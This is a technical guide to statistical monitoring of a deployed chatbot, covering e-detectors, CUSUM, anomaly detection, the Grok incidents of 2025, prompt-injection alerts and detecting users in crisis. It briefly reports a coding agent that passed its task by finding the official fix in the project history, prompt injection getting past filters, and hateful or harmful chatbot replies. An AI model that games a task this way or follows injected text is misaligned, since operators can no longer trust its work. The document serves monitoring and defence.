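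If the true rate is 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 1.1 + 0.96 × 0.9958 = 1, so she breaks even on average. If the rate is lower, she loses on average. If it is 4.4%, her money tends to grow. Her money at any moment is an e-value, and the sequence of these values is an e-process. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an e-process as a non-negative sequence whose expected value, when nothing has changed, is at most 1 under any stopping rule.

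If nothing has changed, the game is fair, and the gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, she could plan to stop at $20 and would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The operator can therefore check hourly, stop early or collect more data, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

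The next table applies this bet to the same eight days. The multiplier for a day with $x$ refusals is $1.1^x \times 0.9958^{2000-x}$. In the last column, the bet restarts every day, as explained below.

| Day | Refusals | Multiplier for the day | One bet from day 1 | New $1 bet every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 94 | 2.72 | 3.34 | 6.06 |
| 3 | 83 | 0.91 | 3.04 | 6.43 |
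| 4 | 97 | 3.67 | 11.2 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 88 | 1.50 | 16.7 | 42.3 |
| 6 | 95 | 3.01 | 50.2 | 130 |
| 7 | 91 | 2.02 | 101 | 265 |
| 8 | 93 | 2.46 | 250 | 655 |

The single bet passes $20 on day 6, two days before the CUSUM's alarm, but only because it began on the day of the change. A normal day with 80 refusals multiplies the money by 0.68. After 30 such days, the original dollar would have shrunk to less than a thousandth of a cent, and a one-standard-error rise would then take about five weeks to bring it to $20.

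Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet every day. If $L_t$ is the multiplier for day $t$, they offer two update rules:

$$M^{SR}_t = L_t\,(M^{SR}_{t-1} + 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M^{CU}_t = L_t \max(M^{CU}_{t-1},\, 1)$$

The e-SR rule, named after the statisticians Shiryaev and Roberts, adds up all the bets, and the e-CUSUM rule keeps only the most successful one. If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 365, false alarms come at least 365 days apart on average. The game is fair and the gambler puts in one dollar a day, so to hold $365 or more when she stops, she must on average have played for at least 365 days. In the example, e-SR passes 365 on day 8. E-CUSUM has reached only 250 by then, the same as the single bet, because that bet never fell below $1. With equal thresholds, e-SR is never slower than e-CUSUM, and Shin and colleagues recommend it when the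 operator can't work out a tighter threshold for e-CUSUM.

A 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits a question with a definite start, such as whether the update of 1 March raised the refusal rate. Monitoring with no end date needs a limit on how often false alarms occur. Shin and colleagues show how to keep the stricter 5% limit while restarting the bets, by giving them starting stakes that add up to no more than $1. The detection delay then usually grows the longer the monitor has been running.

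The main advantage of these restarted schemes, called e-detectors, is that they need few assumptions. Shin and colleagues tested one on the score margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With the threshold set for 1,000 games between false alarms, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned. A judge model's scores between 0 and 1 are also bounded, so the same method would work for them. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors are the first methods for many problems of this kind to have a proven limit on false alarms.

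The guarantee still depends on the baseline. In the refusal example, the chance that the chatbot refuses the next request must be at most 4%, given everything that came before. This doesn't hold on days when refusals are normally more common, or when a user who has just been refused tries again. The operator can allow for small differences by betting against a rate of 4.2% instead of 4%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to unknown baseline distributions by using the weakest evidence against any candidate distribution.

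For a simple daily count with a long, steady baseline, a CUSUM works well and is easier to explain. E-detectors are more useful for irregular scores, or when people want to check the evidence at unplanned times.

### Many measures at once

An operator may chart refusals, flattery and unsafe advice separately for several topics and languages. Fifty independent three-sigma charts give 50 × 0.27% = 0.135 false alarms a day, or about one a week.

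One remedy is to make every threshold stricter. To get back to one false alarm a year across all fifty charts, each Shewhart chart needs limits of about four standard errors. Its average delay in detecting a one-standard-error rise then goes from 44 days to more than 800. With a CUSUM, raising $h$ from 5 to about 8.7 gives the same overall false alarm rate, and the delay grows only from 10 days to about 18.

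False discovery control instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the operator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and raises alarms for that measure and all those with smaller p-values. With fifty measures and $q$ = 10%, the first four limits are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0035 and 0.0072, and the rest are large, the procedure flags all four measures. A fixed limit of 0.002 would flag only two.

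This works well after a model update, when many measures may have changed at once. It is a poor daily alarm because, even when nothing has changed, it allows up to a 10% chance of a false alarm each day, which could mean one every ten days.

Grouping also reduces the number of alerts. If a provider's new filter raises refusals on ten topics, one alert with ten readings attached is more useful than ten alerts about the same event. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, even if the measures are correlated, so the operator can average all fifty and use the threshold of 365 once. However, each measure has a weight of only one fiftieth in the average, so if only one changes, as in the refusal example, the delay is about ten days longer.

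It makes sense to combine these methods and divide a fixed budget of false alarms among the measures. An operator who can accept one false alarm a month might allow one every 300 days from each of five safety measures and one every 2,700 days from each of the other 45. Half the budget then goes to the measures where a delay could hurt someone, and reviewers know roughly how many false alarms to expect.

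### Weekly cycles, planned updates and small groups

Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues (2022), in *High-quality Conversational Systems*, proposed using statistical control to monitor business chatbots' performance measures and warned that the topics users raise can change periodically. They tested only the pre-release parts of their method, so they provide no evidence of how well such alarms work on a live chatbot. The delays in this section come from theory and simulation rather than live chatbots.

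Suppose the example chatbot normally refuses 4.6% of requests on Mondays and 3.9% on other days, which averages 4%. A three-sigma chart with one baseline for the whole week would give two or three false alarms a year on Mondays alone. A Monday reading of 5% from 2,000 conversations is less than one standard error above the normal Monday rate. A separate baseline for each day of the week solves this but takes longer to build, since eight weeks of data include only eight Mondays.

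The operator can also chart weekly totals, because every week contains one of each day. With 14,000 conversations a week, a three-sigma chart would detect the rise to 4.44% in about 19 days and give a false alarm every seven years. A weekly chart could miss a large fault until the end of the week, so a daily chart with wide limits should run alongside it.

The operator knows when a planned update will happen and can run the same probes before and after it. An ordinary 5% test is suitable because this is a single comparison. The live alarms should stay on during the update, since an unplanned fault may occur at the same time. The operator can make the CUSUM more sensitive by starting both totals at $h/2$ instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-error shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the time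 between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. The head start is just as useful after a repair that may not have worked.

An average can also hide a serious change in a small group. Suppose 2% of users write in Welsh, and the chatbot's refusal rate for them jumps from 4% to 14%. The overall rate rises by only 0.2 points, less than half a standard error, and a CUSUM would take more than five weeks to detect it. The daily sample contains about 40 Welsh conversations. An alarm set at six or more refusals a day among them would catch the change in two days on average, with a false alarm about every 200 days. Thirty such groups would produce a false alarm about every week, so their thresholds must be set with those false alarms counted toward the same overall limit. Input shift can also move the overall rate by changing the size of a group.

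### Rolling baselines and resets

A rolling baseline, such as the average of the past 28 days, adapts to seasonal changes but also to slow drift. If the refusal rate rises by 0.1 points a week, as in the earlier weekly example, the rolling average trails the current rate by about two weeks, so the gap levels off at 0.2 points however high the rate climbs. A three-sigma chart would take more than five months on average to raise an alarm, and by then the rate would be above 6%. With a fixed baseline of 4%, a CUSUM would catch the drift after about a month, when the rate was around 4.5%.

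A fixed baseline eventually needs updating, because some changes are deliberate or harmless. Someone has to decide which changes to correct and which to accept into the baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues say the field still lacks clear guidelines on when to update the baseline and which data to use.

A workable rule is to reset a baseline only after someone has investigated the cause, read a sample of the new replies and accepted the new behaviour. The new rate should also have been steady for at least four weeks, so that the new baseline covers several weekly cycles. If the behaviour is worse and the operator can fix it, the old baseline stays. A high number of alarms never justifies a reset by itself, although frequent false alarms are a good reason to recheck the limits. During those four weeks, a temporary chart centred on the new rate can catch any further change.

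As with endpoint fingerprints, the operator should keep the original baseline and chart the total change from it. Five baseline resets of 0.3 percentage points may each look reasonable, but together they raise the refusal rate from 4% to 5.5%.

Every baseline reset also needs a written record. The Stability Monitor of Leshin and colleagues automatically logs change events and the stable periods between them, but dates don't explain why someone accepted a change. A fuller entry might read: "3 August: refusal baseline changed from 4.0% to 4.5%, using 56,000 conversations from 6 July to 2 August. Cause: new filter on 28 June, confirmed by the provider. The safety lead read 200 refusals and accepted the change. Previous baseline kept as version 3."

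## Finding anomalies that no rule anticipated

A control chart tracks a measure that someone chose in advance. If a chatbot started bringing up one political subject in answers about baseball, charts of refusals, flattery and unsafe advice might all stay flat. To notice such a change, the operator needs a detector that compares new conversations with the baseline without relying on a predefined list of faults.

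A *point anomaly* is a single event that is improbable in any setting. In August 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok sent users gibberish, mainly on its Grok Lite web platform, according to the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). Any one of those replies would stand out. A *contextual anomaly* is improbable only where it occurs. "The dragon will guard your gold until spring" is a normal reply from a storytelling chatbot, but not from a bank's. A *collective anomaly* is a group of events that look ordinary one at a time but are improbable together. For example, one reply containing the phrase "as every lighthouse keeper knows" would only seem oddly worded, but 400 such replies in an hour, on travel, cooking and tax, would be an anomaly.

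### How detectors score an event

The simplest detector embeds each reply and measures the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the baseline replies. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025), a comparison of detectors on text, uses the third nearest. If baseline replies are typically 0.15 from their third nearest neighbour and a new reply is 0.42 away, the new reply is unusual. This detector treats anything that resembles a few baseline replies as normal, including faults already present in the baseline. It also flags replies on legitimate but rare subjects, such as beekeeping in Welsh. A variant called the local outlier factor reduces these false alarms by comparing the density of replies around the new reply with the density around its neighbours.

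An isolation forest cuts the data up at random. Each tree repeatedly picks one of the embedding's numbers and a random cut-off until every reply is alone in its own compartment. A reply far from the rest needs few cuts. With $h(x)$ as the number of cuts and $c$ as the average number for a sample of that size, the usual score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c}$$

For samples of 256 replies, $c$ is about 10.2. A reply that takes 10.2 cuts on average to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes four scores 0.76. The method treats crowded regions as normal. On text, it can miss anomalies because each cut uses only one number, while an embedding spreads meaning over thousands. A reply that is odd only in its combination of features may take as many cuts to isolate as any other.

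Both methods depend on what the embedding captures. Xiao and Fan tested 33 embeddings, averaging the AUC for each over ten detectors. The best embedding reached 0.98 when one category of Wikipedia entry was normal and the others were anomalies. Results were much worse when favourable film reviews were normal and hostile ones were anomalies. Every embedding scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on IMDB reviews, about the same as guessing, and between 0.49 and 0.72 on a collection of single sentences from reviews. These embeddings apparently separate subjects much better than attitudes. On spam text messages, the AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 depending on the embedding, so the operator should test several. Detectors based on deep learning did no better than simple ones.

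A third approach uses a language model as a reference and computes how improbable it finds the reply:

$$s(y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the user's message and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the reply. If the tokens have a typical probability of 30%, the score is 1.2, while for gibberish with a typical probability of 0.1% it is 6.9. Any text the reference model would readily write counts as normal, so a fluent falsehood goes undetected. Serial numbers and unusual names raise the score even when nothing is wrong with the reply. A reply stuck in a loop gets a very low score, because each repetition makes the next more predictable. The operator therefore needs alarms for both very high and very low scores.

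The operator can also ask a judge model to report anything unusual. Without examples from the baseline, the judge must rely on its training to decide what is usual. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. The agent was supposed to fix a software fault, but it searched the project's history and found the official fix. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, called this a routine step. It recognised the problem only after Zhong and colleagues gave it a report describing the exploit.

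Their own tool leaves the judgement to a person. It summarises each action without the details of the task, embeds the summaries, places them on a two-dimensional map and computes for each point $p$

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat{f}_g$ is the density of group $g$ on the map and $K$ is the number of groups. A large value marks behaviour that is more common in this group than in the others. In three collections of actions, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed misbehaviour after one, four and three actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. For a chatbot, the groups could be today's replies and the baseline's, which would make the method suitable for collective anomalies. It can't find a fault that is equally common in every group. The evidence also comes from coding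 agents, and in one collection the misbehaviour made up 2% of the actions, which is far more than most chatbot faults.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags its account. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed that account's system prompt without approval. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement, which is reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The statement doesn't include the new wording.

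Grok answered users' questions about business software and a baseball player's statistics with remarks about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI gave no end time, but 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) says the behaviour lasted a few hours. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. This time xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review of changes and have a team on duty around the clock for incidents that automated systems miss.

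The July incident began at about 11 p.m. on the 7th, when a code update restored outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines xAI blamed. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprompted.

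xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m. Even if nobody at xAI noticed until just before noon, the faulty version stayed up for another three hours. When xAI froze the account, users could still talk to Grok in private, KION reported.

xAI blamed neither incident on the model's weights, so an endpoint test that leaves out the system prompt would probably have found nothing. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring concentrates on the model's own inputs and outputs, and that none of their 94 sources covers a whole production system. Watching xAI's published prompts wouldn't have helped in July either, because the line about political correctness did not appear in their history, as Willison pointed out.

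### What could have caught them, and how soon

A nearest-neighbour detector that looked only at the replies would probably have missed the May 2025 incident, because a coherent reply about farm murders would have had many neighbours. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) labelled a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and found that politics came up in 38% of them, crime in 12% and war in 10%. The sample includes the day of the incident, but a few hours out of 83 days can hardly have changed these shares.

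The replies were contextual anomalies, so a detector had to take the question into account. A reference model would assign a very low probability to a sentence about South Africa after a question about baseball. If xAI had used Grok's own model as the reference, it would have had to supply the approved system prompt, because the altered prompt made those replies likely.

The replies were also a collective anomaly, which a program can find by counting phrases. Suppose it checks 2,000 replies an hour, and a phrase normally appears in one reply in 10,000. If the altered prompt puts the phrase in 5% of replies, the program will find about 17 cases in the first ten minutes, compared with an average of 0.03 normally. If the share is only 0.5%, it will find about ten in the first hour, compared with 0.2 normally. News stories also make phrases surge, so the program should count a phrase only when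 the users in the thread haven't used it.

That last rule would have worked badly in July. The old instructions made Grok pick up the tone of the thread and reinforce any hate speech in it, so many of the replies fitted their context. But any operator can anticipate hate speech, and an ordinary classifier with an alarm on the share of flagged replies would have been enough. If the classifier normally flags 0.2% of replies and the share rises to 1%, a sample of 2,000 an hour will contain about 20 flagged replies instead of four. The alarm would have gone off around midnight. xAI did not say what share of replies either fault affected, so these times depend on assumed shares.

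An alarm at midnight could have cut the 16 hours to one or two if someone on duty had the authority to switch the account off. Less than two months earlier, xAI had promised a round-the-clock team. The problem came back in March 2026, when X was investigating new racist posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

A later fault would have been much harder to catch. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, and some searches returned the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Few people ask a chatbot its surname, so the share of affected replies would have stayed tiny. A detector that scored each reply individually could have caught the fault, but only if it covered all replies rather than a sample.

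### One session or the share of sessions

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate alerts for single sessions and for the whole population of sessions. The chatbot looks up documents before it answers, and its filters check for prompt injection, which is text written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The system sends a session alert when the filters act more than $k$ times within $w$ turns of one conversation. It sends a population alert when the share of sessions with at least one flag exceeds its baseline by enough standard errors to be significant at the 1% level, the same calculation as on a Shewhart chart.

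Ahmed and colleagues tested neither alert, since their experiments used single messages, but their false positive rate of 4.8% per message gives an idea of how the alerts would behave. With $k$ = 3 and $w$ = 10, if false flags occur independently, about one harmless ten-turn session in 1,100 will have four or more. At 100,000 such sessions a day, that is nearly 90 false alerts. In practice, false flags cluster, so a student who asks about computer security all evening could cause several more.

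The population alert can miss small attacks because many harmless sessions are flagged. At a false-flag rate of 4.8% per message, 39% of harmless ten-turn sessions contain at least one flag. With 5,000 sessions an hour, the flagged share has to pass about 40.5% to trigger the alert, so an attack has to reach roughly 2.6% of sessions for an even chance of detection in a given hour. Counting only the filters' most confident flags would lower the baseline and make smaller attacks detectable. An hourly test at the 1% level also gives a false alarm about every four days, so a CUSUM of the same share would be better.

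A session alert is suited to catching an attacker who tries one trick after another, because a single session barely changes the population's share. When a fault affects many people once each, a population alert is more suitable. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users invoked Grok only once. The sample misses some repeat use, but a rule that requires four flags in one session still would not have triggered for most of the people who saw the May replies.

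Neither alert counts attacks that the filters miss. The filter most likely to react to an unexpected topic compares each reply's embedding with that of one reference reply in the intended style, and escalates the reply if the cosine distance exceeds 0.40. That may suit a customer-support chatbot, but Grok covers a much wider range of topics, so a single reference reply would make much of its normal output look anomalous. Even in the customer-support tests, 32 of 284 attacks got past all the filters, and in seven of those the style had changed by less than the threshold.

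### Tests with planted anomalies

An operator may have no past incidents on which to test a detector, so researchers plant known anomalies in test data. Xiao and Fan did this by relabelling ordinary collections of text, and anomalies made up between 12% and 62.5% of their test data. Real anomalies are much rarer, so a larger share of alerts will be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal replies. About 99% of its flags are correct if half the replies are anomalies, but fewer than 1% are correct if one reply in 10,000 is an anomaly.

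Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, planted ten kinds of covert influence, such as undisclosed product promotion, in half the replies to 4,000 prompts. They trained classifiers on embeddings of the replies, then tested them on the same behaviour in a new topic. For several kinds, the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct, fell below 0.15 because the classifiers had mostly learned the topic. Judge models that did well in controlled tests did badly when they were not told which kind of influence to look for, and more capable models did not close the gap. Srivastav and colleagues had made the influence obvious and confined it to single replies, so subtler cases would be harder to detect.

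Much of what a detector finds will be new but harmless, such as questions about a film released that morning. Zhong and colleagues therefore measure how much a reviewer has to read before finding a real problem, which is more useful to an operator than accuracy on a balanced test. Missed problems are harder to measure. If a chatbot has flattered its users since release, a detector that learns its baseline from those conversations will score flattery as normal, and only a probe or rule designed for flattery will find it.

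For a more realistic test, an operator can have a copy of the chatbot answer 1% of a day's stored messages under a tampered system prompt, mix those replies into a copy of the day's log, and record how long the alarm takes to go off. Repeating the test with 0.1% of the messages helps estimate the smallest fault the monitor can catch. Someone who did not build the detector should write the tampered prompt. The test still covers only faults that a person can imagine. Few testers would have guessed, for example, that telling a chatbot to reply like a human could contribute to it praising Hitler.

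When a reviewer confirms a new kind of anomaly, the operator can describe it in the judge's instructions. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this raised the AUC of weaker judges by up to 6.5 percentage points.

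## Detecting users in crisis

Crisis signals are often too common to stand out as anomalies, so the operator has to decide what counts as a crisis and build a separate detector for it.

### What counts as a crisis

A single label such as "mental health risk" would cover people who need different responses, so the table separates six things to detect. For each, it gives an example of harmless text that a detector could mistake for it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is a state of extreme energy in which people often sleep little and take risks.

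| What to detect | Example | Harmless text that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | "I wish I could fall asleep and not wake up" | A user quotes a sad song |
| A plan or intent to die | "I've written the letters. It'll be Friday" | A novelist wants help with a character's last letter |
| Psychosis or mania | "I haven't slept for two nights and I know I'm invincible" | A student jokes after finishing an essay at dawn |
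| Harmful emotional reliance | "I've stopped seeing my friends because you understand me better" | A user says she enjoys the conversations |
| A threat to someone else | "I know when he gets home, and tonight he'll pay for it" | A player plans an attack in a game |
| A reply that makes any of these worse | The chatbot agrees that the user's family would be better off without him | A character says this in a story the user asked for |

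A detector that reads only users' messages can't find harmful replies, and a reply can do harm even if it doesn't encourage suicide. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that an open-source model became less likely to invite a person to keep talking as signs of suicidal thoughts or behaviour accumulated. Someone who has just disclosed such thoughts may take this as rejection.

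Researchers define crises differently, which changes how many users are counted as in crisis. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) divides crises into six kinds: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, panic or acute anxiety, thoughts of hurting others, drug or alcohol problems (including withdrawal), and dangerous risk-taking. It has no separate category for psychosis. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes psychosis, abuse and neglect but not panic. *Between Help and Harm* classifies "I wish I didn't exist anymore" as a suicidal thought, but a definition that requires a plan or explicit intent would exclude it.

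The number of conversations flagged also depends on how strict the detector is. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had a judge model read each of 10,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, four times. The model flagged 576 conversations for possible suicide or self-harm risk in at least one reading, but only 258 in at least three.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

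OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of crisis are among ChatGPT's users. The last column applies the shares of users to the example chatbot.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,500 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,500 |

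For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added because some users show more than one sign. Depending on the overlap, between 1,500 and 3,700 users per million show at least one.

The unit is also easy to mistake. The 0.15% is a share of users, but heise online's article *ChatGPT* gave it as a share of conversations. If a million users hold three million conversations a week, that misreading would give 4,500 conversations instead of 1,500 people.

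OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of sensitive conversation and used them to measure live traffic. It calls the result an initial analysis and warns that the figures may change materially. It did not publish the sample size, the detection system's error rates or any correction for false positives. When so few users are flagged, that correction could change the result completely. Suppose the system detected 90% of real cases and flagged 0.15% of users. The true share would be about 0.16% if the false positive rate were 0.01%, but about 0.06% if it were 0.1%. If it were 0.15%, false positives could account for every flagged user.

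The post also reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. For comparison, two people answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would agree half the time. The 71 to 77% figure doesn't measure how often clinicians would agree that a user was in danger.

There are no newer figures for prevalence. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, but doesn't update the percentage in crisis. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) therefore applied the old 0.15% to that total to get 1.35 million people a week. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the lack of public knowledge largely on the companies' "intentional opacity".

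The 0.15% figure may not apply to other operators' chatbots. In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, clinicians found suicide or self-harm content in six, or 1%. A chatbot that helps with tax forms would probably have a much lower rate.

### Keywords, classifiers and whole histories

A keyword detector compares each message with a list of phrases such as "kill myself". It takes almost no compute, and anyone can see why it fired. But it flags "this commute makes me want to kill myself", and it misses "unalive" unless someone has added that word to the list. Nelson and colleagues give other examples of coded language, including "13'ing" for suicide and "relief lines" for self-harm scars.

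A message classifier assigns each message to a category, often with a probability, and can recognise wording that isn't on any list. However, it reads one message at a time, so it can miss meaning that depends on earlier ones. One Ash user explained a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and scars, and colours stood for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's classifier did not raise a flag.

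A model that reads the whole history would have both the coded message and the explanation of the code. It can also combine weak signs. Suppose a certain kind of remark, such as a mention of giving away a pet, is five times as common among users in crisis as among others. If 0.15% of users are in crisis, one such remark raises the probability that a user is in crisis to about 0.7%. Three different remarks of this strength multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which raises the probability to about 16%. This assumes that the remarks are independent. A user going through a divorce may make all three without being in danger, so the real gain is smaller.

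*SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested the value of context on 13,312 excerpts from Chinese group chats on Telegram. Models did worse without the surrounding messages, and signs of high risk appeared only after several turns.

Some signs of crisis are spread over separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A wrong note about a past suicide threat could affect how the chatbot responds to someone weeks later.

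Having a large model read every history is expensive. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) escalates only ambiguous posts to more elaborate checks. An operator could similarly run a cheap classifier on every message and a larger model on the histories of flagged users. Cases that the first stage misses never reach the second, so two stages that each catch 95% of the cases they receive catch only about 90% between them. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging users.

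Fiction is hard for all three methods because a novelist and a person in danger can write the same sentence. Anthropic's classifier on Claude.ai handles this by also flagging fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm, and the user then sees a banner with sources of help. The banner does little harm to a novelist, and it can also reach people who describe their own situation as a story. Because novelists see it too, the number of banners shown can't be used to count people in crisis.

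People can also give a harmless purpose to get a dangerous answer. Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to requests about suicide and self-harm. Kimi K2's share of harmful replies rose from 12.7% to 58.1%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 29% to 23%. A chatbot can also mistake a real danger for a joke. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have taken this as play and encouraged it.

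### Weaker safeguards in long conversations

In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many more messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also said that some harmful content got through because a classifier underestimated its severity. These faults need different repairs because the first is in the model that writes the replies and the second is in the detector.

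Tests that use single messages can miss many of a chatbot's failures. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 97.2% and 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but the figures fell to 56% and 86% in conversations of several turns. The longer test also set a higher standard, which included asking clarifying questions and offering help without being overbearing, so length may not explain the whole drop.

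OpenAI has since reported progress. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no starting rate. If this is a relative gain, the rate of safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

In October 2026, OpenAI said that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. At the 99% rate, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 40% chance of including at least one failure if failures were independent, though they probably cluster, as refusals do. Operators should therefore report the share of conversations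 with a failure as well as the share of replies.

### How many alerts are correct

Even an accurate detector produces many false alerts when few users are in crisis. The share of alerts that are correct, the positive predictive value, is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

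Specificity is the share of users not in crisis whom the detector does not flag. Suppose 1,500 of the example chatbot's million users (0.15%) are in crisis in a given week. A detector with 90% sensitivity finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, about 12%, are correct.

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% cuts false alerts to about 1,000 and raises the share of alerts that are correct from 12% to 57%. Perfect sensitivity, with specificity still at 99%, would find the 150 people the detector had missed but raise that share only to 13%.

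The calculation treats each user as one case, but a message classifier checks every message. If a user sends ten harmless messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, the chance of at least one false flag is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%. A specificity of 99.9% per message therefore becomes about 99% per user per week, which brings the share of correct alerts back down to about 12%. False flags tend to cluster on the same users, so specificity per user usually falls by less than this. The operator should measure specificity for whatever unit triggers an alert.

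### Tests of crisis recognition

Nelson and colleagues tested a classifier that their employer, Verily, had built. They used 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about crises, and 794 messages from an NVIDIA collection. They also tested OpenAI's general moderation model. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, compared their judge model with clinicians who read the 600 random conversations without seeing its verdicts. The last column gives the share of alerts that would be correct if 0.15% of the checked texts came from people in crisis.

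| Detector and test material | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's classifier, simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16% |
| Verily's classifier, NVIDIA's messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 39% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, NVIDIA's messages | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1% |
| Slingshot's judge model, real conversations | 100% | 99.2% | 15% |

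Both message classifiers had much higher specificity on the simulated messages than on NVIDIA's, probably because the simulated set was easy. Its harmless messages dealt with things like appointments and insurance, which are easier to tell apart from a crisis than an angry joke or a sad poem. Of the crisis messages, 91% stated the risk directly, and the two clinicians who labelled the set almost never disagreed.

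Slingshot's judge had 100% sensitivity, but this was measured on only six cases, so the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%. On Ash, where risk is more common than 0.15%, six of the judge's 11 flags were correct.

Establishing high specificity takes many examples. Even if a detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 harmless conversations, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%. An operator who wants to claim 99.9% specificity therefore needs at least 3,000 harmless conversations, drawn at random from live use.

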